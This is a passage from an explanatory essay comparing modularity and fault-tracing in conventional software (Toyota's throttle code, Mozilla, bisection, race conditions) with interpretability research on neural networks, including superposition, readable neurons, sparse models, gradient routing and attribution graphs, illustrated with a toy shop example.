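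Barr, who had spent about 18 months on the code with a team of engineers, gave more specific evidence. The software ran 24 tasks, small programs that were all supposed to run continuously. One of them, which the court called Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and stored the answer in a global variable. Another task read that variable and drove the throttle motor. The software kept backup copies of many important variables to detect corruption, but not of this one. If a fault elsewhere changed that variable, the motor task would respond as if the driver had pressed the accelerator.

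Task X also contained all five of the software's fail-safe modes, so a fault that stopped the task could disable both the throttle calculation and the protection against its failure. Barr's slides include a vehicle test in which the task stopped while the cruise control was set to 68 miles per hour. The car went above 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. Barr could not be certain which defect had caused the crash, but thought the most likely explanation was that Task X had stopped.

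In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), Koopman explained that safety engineers divide a system into fault containment regions. A fault can do anything inside its own region but can't spread beyond it. The Camry had two chips, one meant to check the other, but Koopman said that they shared an input converter and so counted as a single region. The software's tasks had separate names and jobs, as modules should, but nothing reliably stopped a fault in one from affecting another.

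### Climate models with interdependent parts

Climate models can fail to be modular in a different way, even if programmers can replace one part without changing the code of the others. The models have separate parts for the atmosphere, the ocean, ice and so on. In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that scientists can't assess these parts separately, because they have repeatedly adjusted the parts to work together. When a model fits past temperatures well or badly, they can't tell which part is responsible.

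Suppose the cloud part of a climate model lets in too much sunlight, and modellers have compensated by making the ice reflect more than real ice does. The two errors roughly cancel, so the model gets the temperature about right. If someone then replaces the cloud part with a more accurate one that fits the same interface, the model as a whole becomes less accurate because it is now too cold.

Lenhard and Winsberg called this fuzzy modularity. They thought it would be hard to undo, because each version of a model builds on adjustments scientists made to earlier versions.

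### Features that affect every other feature

Commercial software often becomes tangled because customers want features that affect the whole product. hpc.social's *Large software systems* quotes the software engineer Sean Goedecke on two examples. Every new feature needs a policy control once a product lets organisations set policies for their members, and translations once the product is available in several languages.

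Goedecke writes that eventually someone asks whether a large EU customer that runs the product on its own servers is entitled to a certain feature, and nobody knows, so people have to read the code or try it. According to the post on hpc.social, they often also have to ask the teams involved, because the code may not show what a team intended.

Better design can reduce this problem but not remove it. The shop could put all its translations in one module, but somebody would still have to supply a translation for every new message. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features can interact in 45 pairs, and if customers can switch each feature on or off separately, there are 1,024 combinations.

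### Losing modularity and restoring it

Most of these systems are still modular to some degree. Barr could still identify the task that set the throttle and the variable it used. Goedecke's colleagues could eventually find out what a customer was entitled to. The Core's share of a system also varies continuously, and Baldwin and colleagues call the boundaries they drew between types of system "necessarily arbitrary".

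However, a gradual loss of modularity can suddenly remove a particular benefit. In the four-file program, one extra link meant that programmers could no longer change any of A, B and C without considering the other two. Fault containment can be lost in the same way. In Koopman's view, two chips that share anything on which safety depends can't fully protect against each other's faults, however separate they are otherwise.

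The Mozilla redesign is good evidence that programmers can restore modularity to a large system. Some of the improvement may have come from deleting code, since the system shrank at the same time. But the system later more than doubled, from 1,508 files to 3,405, while the Core grew only from 223 files to 269. If the programmers had only deleted tangled files, the Core would probably have grown back as the system expanded.

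Two smaller programs improved in a similar way. The Core of the web server Apache fell from more than 12 per cent of the files to about 4 per cent after a major redesign. In the accounting program GnuCash, the Core fell from 70 files to 16 in one release, even though the program nearly doubled in size. Linux's Core shrank from just over 10 per cent to just over 4 per cent in early versions, then grew somewhat in later ones. So programmers may have to keep working to keep the Core small.

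Such redesigns seem to be uncommon. In about three quarters of the systems, Baldwin and colleagues saw no sign of a major effort to reduce the Core. Much tangled code probably stays tangled because nobody thinks separating it is worth the effort.

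## Modules in trained networks

Developers divide a neural network into layers, but training determines what each layer does. Boiten concludes that current networks have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what they do, so developers can't build them in parts, test the parts separately or reuse a part elsewhere. They can only test the whole network, and their tests cover a tiny share of the possible inputs. Boiten thinks better tools won't remove these limits because they result from how the networks work.

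A trained network can sometimes be reused as part of a larger system. In 2023 Haotian Liu and colleagues built LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, from an existing image recognition network and an existing language model. They first trained only a small layer connecting the two, then fine-tuned that layer and the language model together, leaving the image network unchanged. LLaVA's two networks were trained separately before they were joined, but it is harder to find parts inside a single network, where training adjusts all the weights together.

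### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is the best-known reason to expect no readable parts in a trained network. It means that the network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something recognisable, such as the subject of a text.

Suppose the shop trains a network to sort its emails. An email may concern a late parcel, a gift card or a job application, but the layer that records the subject has only two neurons. If each subject counts as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, the network could store all three like this:

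```
neuron 1 = late parcel + job application
neuron 2 = gift card + job application
```

The next layer can work out the subject from the two neurons, treating any negative result as 0:

```
late parcel     = neuron 1 - neuron 2
gift card       = neuron 2 - neuron 1
job application = neuron 1 + neuron 2 - 1
```

| The email concerns | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Late parcel | Gift card | Job application |
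|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a late parcel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a gift card | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a job application | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a gift card in a late parcel | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |

The network classifies every email with a single subject correctly, but it mistakes an email about a gift card in a late parcel for a job inquiry. If emails with two subjects are rare, the network still makes fewer mistakes than it would if it gave two subjects a neuron each and ignored the third, so gradient descent may favor sharing the neurons among all three.

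*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained to reproduce more features than they had neurons. The networks represented only the most important features when features often occurred together, but when each feature was rare, they represented more features than they had neurons, with some interference between them.

Superposition would prevent anyone from understanding a network one neuron at a time. The emails that activate neuron 1 would include both complaints about parcels and job applications, with no common theme. Changing that neuron to improve how the network handles parcel complaints would also affect how it handles job applications. In a large network, each feature might be spread across hundreds of neurons, and each of those neurons might help to store many other features.

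Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating such neurons as proof of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent two features by storing their sum in one neuron and their difference in the other. Both neurons would be polysemantic, even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

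In 2023, evidence suggested that single neurons in language models are hard to interpret. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for the about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. For only 5,203 neurons, under 2 per cent, did the explanation capture more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

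Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For the shop's emails, it would ideally recover the three subjects from the two neurons. But it reproduces the original activations only approximately, and its features partly reflect how people trained it.

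### Early searches for modules

Other researchers looked for groups of neurons rather than the meaning of individual ones. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues treated a network as a set of points joined by links, with larger weights as stronger links. They used an algorithm to divide the points into groups with as little link strength between groups as possible. This is close to a test for what Simon called near decomposability.

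Any network divides more cleanly in some places than in others, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights of trained networks and ran the algorithm again for comparison. The trained networks often divided more cleanly than the shuffled ones, which means that training had put some structure into the arrangement of the weights. The researchers also found ways to encourage this structure during training, with little loss of accuracy in simple networks. The method doesn't show what a group does, though, or whether it has a function that people could describe.

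In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber first chose a function, then froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask, with an on-off switch for each weight, to keep only the weights needed for that function. They could then compare the weights kept for different functions.

One of their networks had to add two separate pairs of numbers. A programmer would write one piece of code for addition and use it twice, but the network learned largely separate weights for the two sums. It therefore had internal structure related to its function, contrary to the broadest reading of Boiten's claim, but lacked the reuse that makes modules efficient. The networks were small and their tasks simple, so neither project could establish what happens inside a modern language model.

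### The dispute over readable neurons

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had given up on neurons too soon. He had helped find some of the evidence that made networks look hopelessly tangled. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

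Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training images the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with at least 99 per cent in the new version. Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks responded to broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger networks had neurons for particular kinds of car. The smaller networks' neurons did not respond to more unrelated things, which they should have done if superposition were the reason some neurons are hard to interpret.

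The essay's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because they can do different jobs, and calls each a pole. Roughly 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Many neurons that seem to have several functions have a single one that expanded to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

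Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A rater who looks only at strong activations will find one job, but a rater who includes the weak ones may find several.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata was stretching the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings.

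Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because a list of what each neuron responds to leaves out how the neurons work together. Similarly, reading the name of every function in a large program would help someone understand it, but they could still have little idea how it reaches a particular result.

### Testing the descriptions

Evidence for more readable neurons had started to appear before the essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that it takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features to account for a model's computations. This removed one of the main reasons for training a sparse autoencoder before studying a model.

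In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces the large MLP layers of an ordinary transformer with many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token.

Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This counts against Boiten's claim that the whole system is involved in every computation. The model calculates those weak activations, but most of them barely affect the result. However, the neurons that matter change from token to token, so nobody could permanently delete 92.2 per cent of them.

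Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

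These results on weak activations all came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number kept rose about twentyfold, to nearly 300,000 per token in the largest model. A larger model could therefore still have readable neurons but be harder to follow as a whole.

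In a transformer, each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the activations that pass from layer to layer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what this addition contributes to the model's answer, since earlier researchers had mostly looked at which texts make a neuron active.

In the shop's email network, neuron 1 pushes towards both "late parcel" and "job application" whenever it is active, and only the "− 1" in the last formula stops a late parcel from registering as both. Shone and Dunlap found that this is rare in real models, where a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

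*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen for what activates them and what they contribute were generally better at detecting harmful text than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons therefore have roles that people can find and use, so Boiten's claim that networks have no structure related to their function no longer holds. How complete the descriptions of these roles are is still unknown, and very little of this work has been done on the largest models.

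### Why a readable neuron is not a module

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, makes the name "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that the model uses it both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. The neuron's effect is easy to describe, but altering it to correct a mistake about the software might also change what the model writes about the Bible.

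A module needs an interface that limits what it can affect. The writer of the delivery program can rely on the rest of the shop's code to use only the fee it returns. A neuron in a transformer has no such boundary, because it adds its output to a list of activations that every later layer can read, much like the global variables in Toyota's engine software. An ordinary network with many layers has a propagation cost of nearly 50 per cent by the measure researchers applied to Linux and Mozilla, although many of the links the measure counts have almost no effect.

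Knowledge can also be spread across many neurons and still be readable. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could see why each one was involved. The same neurons presumably helped with other facts too.

Trained networks are also hard to test part by part. Researchers can check whether a neuron responds to the texts in its description, which is similar to a unit test (a test of one small piece of code by itself). But the description isn't a specification of what the neuron should do, so if the neuron behaves differently, researchers have to correct the description.

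### Training with few connections

Developers could try to make networks more modular during training by removing most of the connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

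Gao and colleagues then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could carry it out. They froze every other part at its average activation so it couldn't respond to the input. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

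The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the model, an attention head (one unit of an attention layer) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model then produces the matching mark. The task used nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's main parts and the rest of the model.

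Gao and colleagues used their understanding of a circuit to predict when a model would make mistakes. The model set the number of square brackets to close by averaging the number of opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 100 tokens give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would treat a very long nested list as a simple one, and tests confirmed this. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

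These circuits come closer to modules than single neurons do. Gao and colleagues found that the model did a task poorly without its circuit and could still do it well with only the circuit. To establish that a circuit is a true module, they would also need to show that nothing else in the model depended on it. Only some parts of the circuits had the same meaning throughout the training data. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the model, far more than those of the quotation-mark circuit, and they doubted that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task.

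Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

Researchers have tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connecting layers that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's activations to represent a different type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. This method might let researchers study one important behaviour of a large model without rebuilding the whole model in sparse form.

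### Deciding where a network learns something

Gradient routing makes a different bargain. It leaves the network densely connected but controls which weights learn from which examples. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method, which blocks part of the gradient during training. In its simplest form, it changes the update rule for a weight to:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × *m* × gradient

The number *m* is 1 if the current example may change this weight and 0 otherwise. The shop could set *m* to 0 for most of its email network whenever the example is a job application, so that only a few chosen neurons learn about job applications. It could later delete those neurons so that the network can't handle them.

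One experiment used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into a short list of numbers. The researchers sent what the network learned from the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the list, and what it learned from 5 to 9 to the other half. A second network, given only the half for 5 to 9, could reconstruct those digits but not the others.

In December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues at Anthropic published a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia, let the articles labelled as biology change only a reserved set of weights, and removed those weights after training. Filtering biology articles out of the training data would miss some, because people and classifiers mislabel articles, and the model would still learn from the ones that remained.

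Routing is less sensitive to labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights hold some biology knowledge, an unlabelled biology article tends to activate them, so they also store much of what the model learns from it. For the same loss of biology knowledge, routing removed less of the model's other knowledge than filtering did. Shilov and colleagues needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the missing knowledge after routing as after a method that suppresses knowledge once ordinary training is finished.

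*Memorization Sinks*, another 2025 paper, applied a similar idea to passages that a model memorises. Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues gave each repeated passage its own set of neurons, which were active whenever that passage came up in training. The model could memorise the passage there while the other neurons learned what the passages had in common. Removing the passage-specific neurons erased much of the memorised text without harming the model's general language ability. The researchers trained models with over a billion weights this way.

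Unlike with ordinary weights, a person decided what these reserved weights were for. But people have to choose the subject before training and label enough examples of it. The method also works less well for knowledge that overlaps with other subjects. A model without its biology weights may still know a good deal of chemistry and could work out some biology from it.

### Experts that people can add and remove

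A mixture-of-experts model has module-like groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Developers usually train all the experts and the router together to reduce the loss, which doesn't require any expert to specialize in a subject. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts the router chose. Some of the choices seemed to follow grammar and layout instead.

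In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI introduced FlexOlmo, a system of separable experts designed to let organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model, adds an expert and trains it on private data. The public part stays frozen during this training, so every expert is trained to work with the same public weights. The institute can then combine the experts into one model without training them together, and can leave any of them out later.

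The institute tested models with up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Combining the public model with the separately trained experts improved its average result by 41 per cent. The combined model also did better than a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. Training experts separately therefore doesn't always make a model much less capable. However, the combined model is much larger than the public one, so it is more expensive to run.

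FlexOlmo is the clearest exception to Boiten's claim that developers can't build a network in parts. Different teams can train experts at different times, and removing one does not change the weights of the others. But each expert contains billions of weights, and its internals are as opaque as those of any other network that size. Its interface also guarantees much less than the delivery program's. The developers know which data an expert learned from but have no specification of what it will add to the model's activations for a given text.

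### Looking for parts after training

Most existing models have neither reserved weights nor separable experts, and retraining them would be expensive. Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for the parts of such a network after training. It divides the weights, while a sparse autoencoder divides the activations.

The shop's email network has six weights that record the subject in its two neurons. In the table on the left below, each row is a neuron, and the columns stand for late parcels, gift cards and job applications. The table is the sum of three simpler ones:

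```
1 0 1     1 0 0     0 0 0     0 0 1
0 1 1  =  0 0 0  +  0 1 0  +  0 0 1
```

For an email about a late parcel, the network needs only the first of the three. Setting the other two to zero leaves both neurons' activations unchanged. The weights separate neatly by subject even though the subjects share neurons.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the parts add up to the original weights and that the network need as few of them as possible for any one input. The parts must also be simple, because otherwise the whole table could count as a single part that the network always uses. Dividing the email network by neuron would give only two parts, but the network would need both for a job application. Dividing it by subject gives three parts, and the network needs only one of them for an email with one subject.

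A person can see the answer for six weights, but finding it in a real network takes a computer search. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), the search starts with a set of candidate parts and estimates how much each one matters for a given input. It runs the network again with only the most important parts and adjusts them until the output matches the original. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* instead removes random amounts of the parts that seem unimportant and checks that the output stays the same. This avoids fixing in advance how many parts an input may use.

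Both papers mainly tested their methods on small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, including networks that stored features in superposition. The methods recovered the expected parts in many cases. Even a perfect decomposition of a large model would not give the parts interfaces, since they would still act through shared activations. People could use it to see which weights work together, much as programmers use a dependency map to plan the redesign of a tangled program.

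As of July 2026, there was no agreed way to divide the weights of an ordinary language model into readable parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore studied weight-sparse models, where it could examine the nonzero weights one at a time, and found explanations for a substantial fraction of them. The same procedure failed for most of the weights in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model that is tiny by current standards.

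## Tracing a failure to its cause

A customer complains to the shop about paying £4 for delivery on a £62 order. The shop corrected the ">" in its delivery program long ago, so the fault must be somewhere else. If code has locality, a programmer should be able to trace the wrong charge to a few lines.

### From a complaint to a line of code

The programmer starts by reproducing the failure, which means making it happen again on purpose. A test order of £62 gets free delivery, as it should. But the customer also used a £15 gift card, and when the programmer adds one to the test order, the £4 charge appears. Delivery is free with a £12 gift card but not with a £13 one, so the charge seems to depend on whether at least £50 is left to pay.

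The programmer then runs the checkout code in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at any chosen line and displays its variables:

```
total = basket_total
if gift_card > 0:
    total = total - gift_card
fee = delivery_fee(total)
```

Stepping through the code means running one line at a time and comparing each value with what it should be. After the first line, "total" is 62. After the third it is 47, which is what the customer still owes. The last line passes 47 to the delivery program, which correctly charges £4 on an order of £47. The mistake is in what the last line passes on. It should be the value of the order, and a gift card is only a way of paying for it. (The owner has to confirm this, since another shop might treat gift cards as discounts.)

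Fault localization tools try to narrow the search automatically. One of them, Tarantula, by James Jones and colleagues, compares how often each line runs in failed and successful tests:

suspicion = share of failed tests that run the line / (share of failed tests that run it + share of successful tests that run it)

If every failed test and one in ten successful tests use a gift card, the subtraction scores 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. The last line runs in every test, so it scores only 0.5. The tool would therefore direct the programmer to the subtraction, which is just above the mistake and close enough to be useful.

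### Searching through old versions

In a large program, the programmer may not know where to start stepping. If an older version worked, bisection can find the change that broke it. Say the version-control system holds 1,000 versions since the last one known to work. The programmer tests version 500. If it charges correctly, the change came later, and if it doesn't, the change came in that version or earlier. Each test halves the number of suspects:

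1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125 → 63 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

That takes ten tests. Searching *N* versions takes about log₂ *N* tests, so a million versions need 20. Git has a command that chooses which version to test next, and it can run the search unattended if the programmer supplies a test. The search might end at a change labelled "Show gift cards in basket" that moved the subtraction above the delivery calculation.

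Bisection assumes that every version before the change works, that every later one fails, and that the test can tell them apart. A failure that appears in only one run out of ten would often send the search the wrong way. The programmer would have to run the test 44 times to have a 99 per cent chance of catching it in a bad version. Bisection may also find a change that only exposed an older mistake.

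### How many lines does a fault involve?

The gift card fault is a single line, but many real faults span more than one. In *Are Faults Localizable?* (2012), Lucia, Thung and colleagues examined 374 faults in three Java programs (the JavaScript engine Rhino, the AspectJ compiler and the text search library Lucene). They compared the code before and after each repair and identified the faulty lines by hand, ignoring changes such as new formatting or renamed variables. When they couldn't tell which lines were at fault, they marked only one or a few.

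| | Rhino | AspectJ | Lucene | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults examined | 32 | 290 | 52 | 374 |
| Faults in one line | 22% | 37% | 19% | 33% |
| Faults in ten lines or fewer | 59% | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Faults in one file | 76% | 77% | 65% | 73% |
| Lines in the largest fault | 957 | 103 | 594 | 957 |
| Files in the most widespread fault | 14 | 56 | 33 | 56 |

Lucia and colleagues concluded that many faults are not localizable, because two thirds involve more than one line and many tools rely on a developer recognising a fault from a single line. The faulty lines were also often far apart. Severe faults were no more scattered than the rest. Ten lines or fewer contained 83 per cent of the severe faults, but there were only 12 faults in the most severe categories.

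For a comparison with neural networks, a fault spanning ten lines is still very local in programs of roughly 49,000 to 88,000 lines. Even the 957-line fault took up only about 2 per cent of Rhino. But the sample contains only faults that somebody had found and fixed, so it probably makes faults look easier to trace than they are.

### Memory corruption and race conditions

A one-line fault can take weeks to find because the failure may appear far from it. Memory corruption often causes this. Suppose the shop's address-label program is written in C and sets aside eight bytes of memory for a postcode. C marks the end of a text with an extra zero byte, so "M1 1AE" takes seven bytes and fits, but "SW1A 1AA" takes nine. The ninth byte, the zero, overwrites whatever comes next in memory. If the free-delivery threshold of 50 is stored there, it becomes 0 on most current processors.

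From then on, every order gets free delivery. A programmer who steps through the delivery code will see that the threshold is 0 but find no line that sets it to 0. The line that does so is in the label-printing code, which is supposed to have nothing to do with delivery and may have run hours earlier.

Programmers can tell a debugger to pause the program whenever a particular piece of memory changes, and it will pause at the line that copies the postcode. Other tools, such as AddressSanitizer, put forbidden zones around variables and stop the program the first time it writes into one. Both work only if the bad write happens again while the tool is running.

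Race conditions are often harder to reproduce. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two simultaneous activities gets to shared data first. For example, two customers might order the shop's last lamp at the same moment. For each customer, the program reads the number in stock, accepts the order if the number is above zero, and writes back one fewer. If it reads 1 for both customers before it writes 0 for either, the shop has sold one lamp twice.

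The two reads and two writes can happen in six different orders, and the lamp is sold twice in four of them. Each read is so soon followed by its write that the failure might occur only once a month. Pausing the program to look at it changes the timing and can make the failure disappear. Trying every order soon becomes impractical, since two activities of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways. Programmers instead use tools that look for unprotected shared data, or that record the order of events so that a failure can be replayed exactly.

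Programmers can, in principle, find both kinds of fault. The label program has one line that writes too far, and the stock program lacks a rule that the second customer must wait for the first. Once someone finds the fault, the explanation is short and can be tested. If the programmer forces both reads to happen first, the shop sells the lamp twice every time. But the evidence may be gone by the time anyone looks. Barr found several ways the Camry's software could fail and still couldn't be certain which had caused the crash. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit, there is no fault in the code to find.

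### Debugging a network like a program

Someone investigating a neural network's wrong answer has some advantages over a programmer tracing a bug. The failure is usually easy to reproduce, and researchers can record every activation, which gives them a more complete record than almost any program leaves.

Researchers can step through a neural network too, but it doesn't help them much. A programmer who knows what the variable "total" stands for can see that 47 is the wrong number to pass on, but a researcher who finds an activation of 0.83 in layer 14 has no idea what it should have been.

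Bisection has a similar problem. If the shop had saved its delivery neuron after each of the four million training steps, 22 tests would find the step at which it began charging £4 on an order of £50, provided that it never switched back. But that step only shifted the weight and the bias by a minute amount, much like the steps before and after it. There would be no mistake to find in it. (Tracing the behaviour to training examples is more informative, but it doesn't explain how the finished network produces its answer.)

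### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching is an experiment for finding out which activations matter to an answer. Researchers run a network on two inputs that give different answers, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. The shop's email network, which records three subjects in two neurons, is small enough to do by hand:

1. Run the network on an email about a late parcel and save the activations. Neuron 1 is 1 and neuron 2 is 0.
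2. Run it on an email about a gift card. Neuron 1 is 0 and neuron 2 is 1, and the answer is "gift card".
3. Run the gift card email again, but replace neuron 1's activation with the saved 1. Let the next layer do its calculation as usual.

Both neurons are now 1, so the network outputs "job application", which neither email was about. Only copying both neurons produces "late parcel". Because of superposition, a researcher who patched one neuron at a time could easily misunderstand this network.

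Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a version of patching called causal tracing to look for facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model normally gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then repeated the noisy run with some of the original activations copied back in, and measured how much of the probability returned:

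share restored = (patched − noisy) / (original − noisy)

If copying an activation raised the probability to 0.462, for example, the share would be 0.461/0.922, or one half. The prompt has nine tokens and the model has 28 layers, so there are 252 places to try. The results form a map of where the network holds information about Seattle as it processes the prompt. Hase and colleagues usually copied five neighbouring layers at a time, which makes the map less precise.

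Patching gives stronger evidence than noticing that a neuron is active whenever Seattle comes up, because the researcher changes something and observes the effect. But the result depends on the direction of copying. Suppose a network answers "late parcel" if either of two neurons is active. Copying one neuron's active value into a run where both are inactive produces that answer, so the neuron looks important. Switching off the same neuron in a run where both are active changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant. If the rule were written in code, a programmer could see the "or" and understand both results.

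### Attribution graphs

Patching can locate important activations without explaining how they led to the answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show the whole path to the answer. Each graph shows the features that were active on a single prompt, with arrows indicating how much each feature strengthened or weakened the others and the final answer.

The email network's wrong answer for a gift card in a late parcel has a simple graph, with three contributions that fully explain the mistake. The late parcel adds 1 to "job application" through neuron 1, the gift card adds 1 through neuron 2, and the formula always subtracts 1. The total is 1, so the network answers "job application".

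For a real language model, researchers first have to train a substitute for its MLP layers that works with more readable features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt they add a correction that makes its output match the original's. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. Each feature's effect on a later one is then its activation multiplied by a fixed number, and the effects can be added up. Finally, they remove weak connections, group similar features and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

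Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even these successes explained only part of what the model was doing. The figure is only a rough guide to how often the method would explain a failure, because the researchers chose the prompts and many of the answers they studied were correct.

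Holding attention fixed is a serious limitation when attention causes the problem. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Purvi Goel and colleagues investigated such a case in the same model. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the same as guessing.

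An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and this determines how much it reads from each one. The researchers found that features for harm in the keys combined with a feature for refusal in the query, so that the heads attended less to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. This is about as close as anyone has come to finding the equivalent of a faulty line of code in a large network, although Anthropic asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

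### Why a model ranked 9.11 above 9.9

In 2024, people noticed that many language models answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had a tool that could help explain why. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Transluce's researchers had recorded what kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained another model to summarise those records in English.

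Researchers asked a model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, got the wrong answer, and looked up which neurons had been most active, especially at the word "bigger". According to their summaries, some of these neurons responded to the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses. This made sense of the mistake, because 9 November comes after 9 September, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

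Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, and wrote that it was the first time he had seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. But he added that the same feat would have been trivial if the fault had been in "a five-line Python program". Such a program might look like this:

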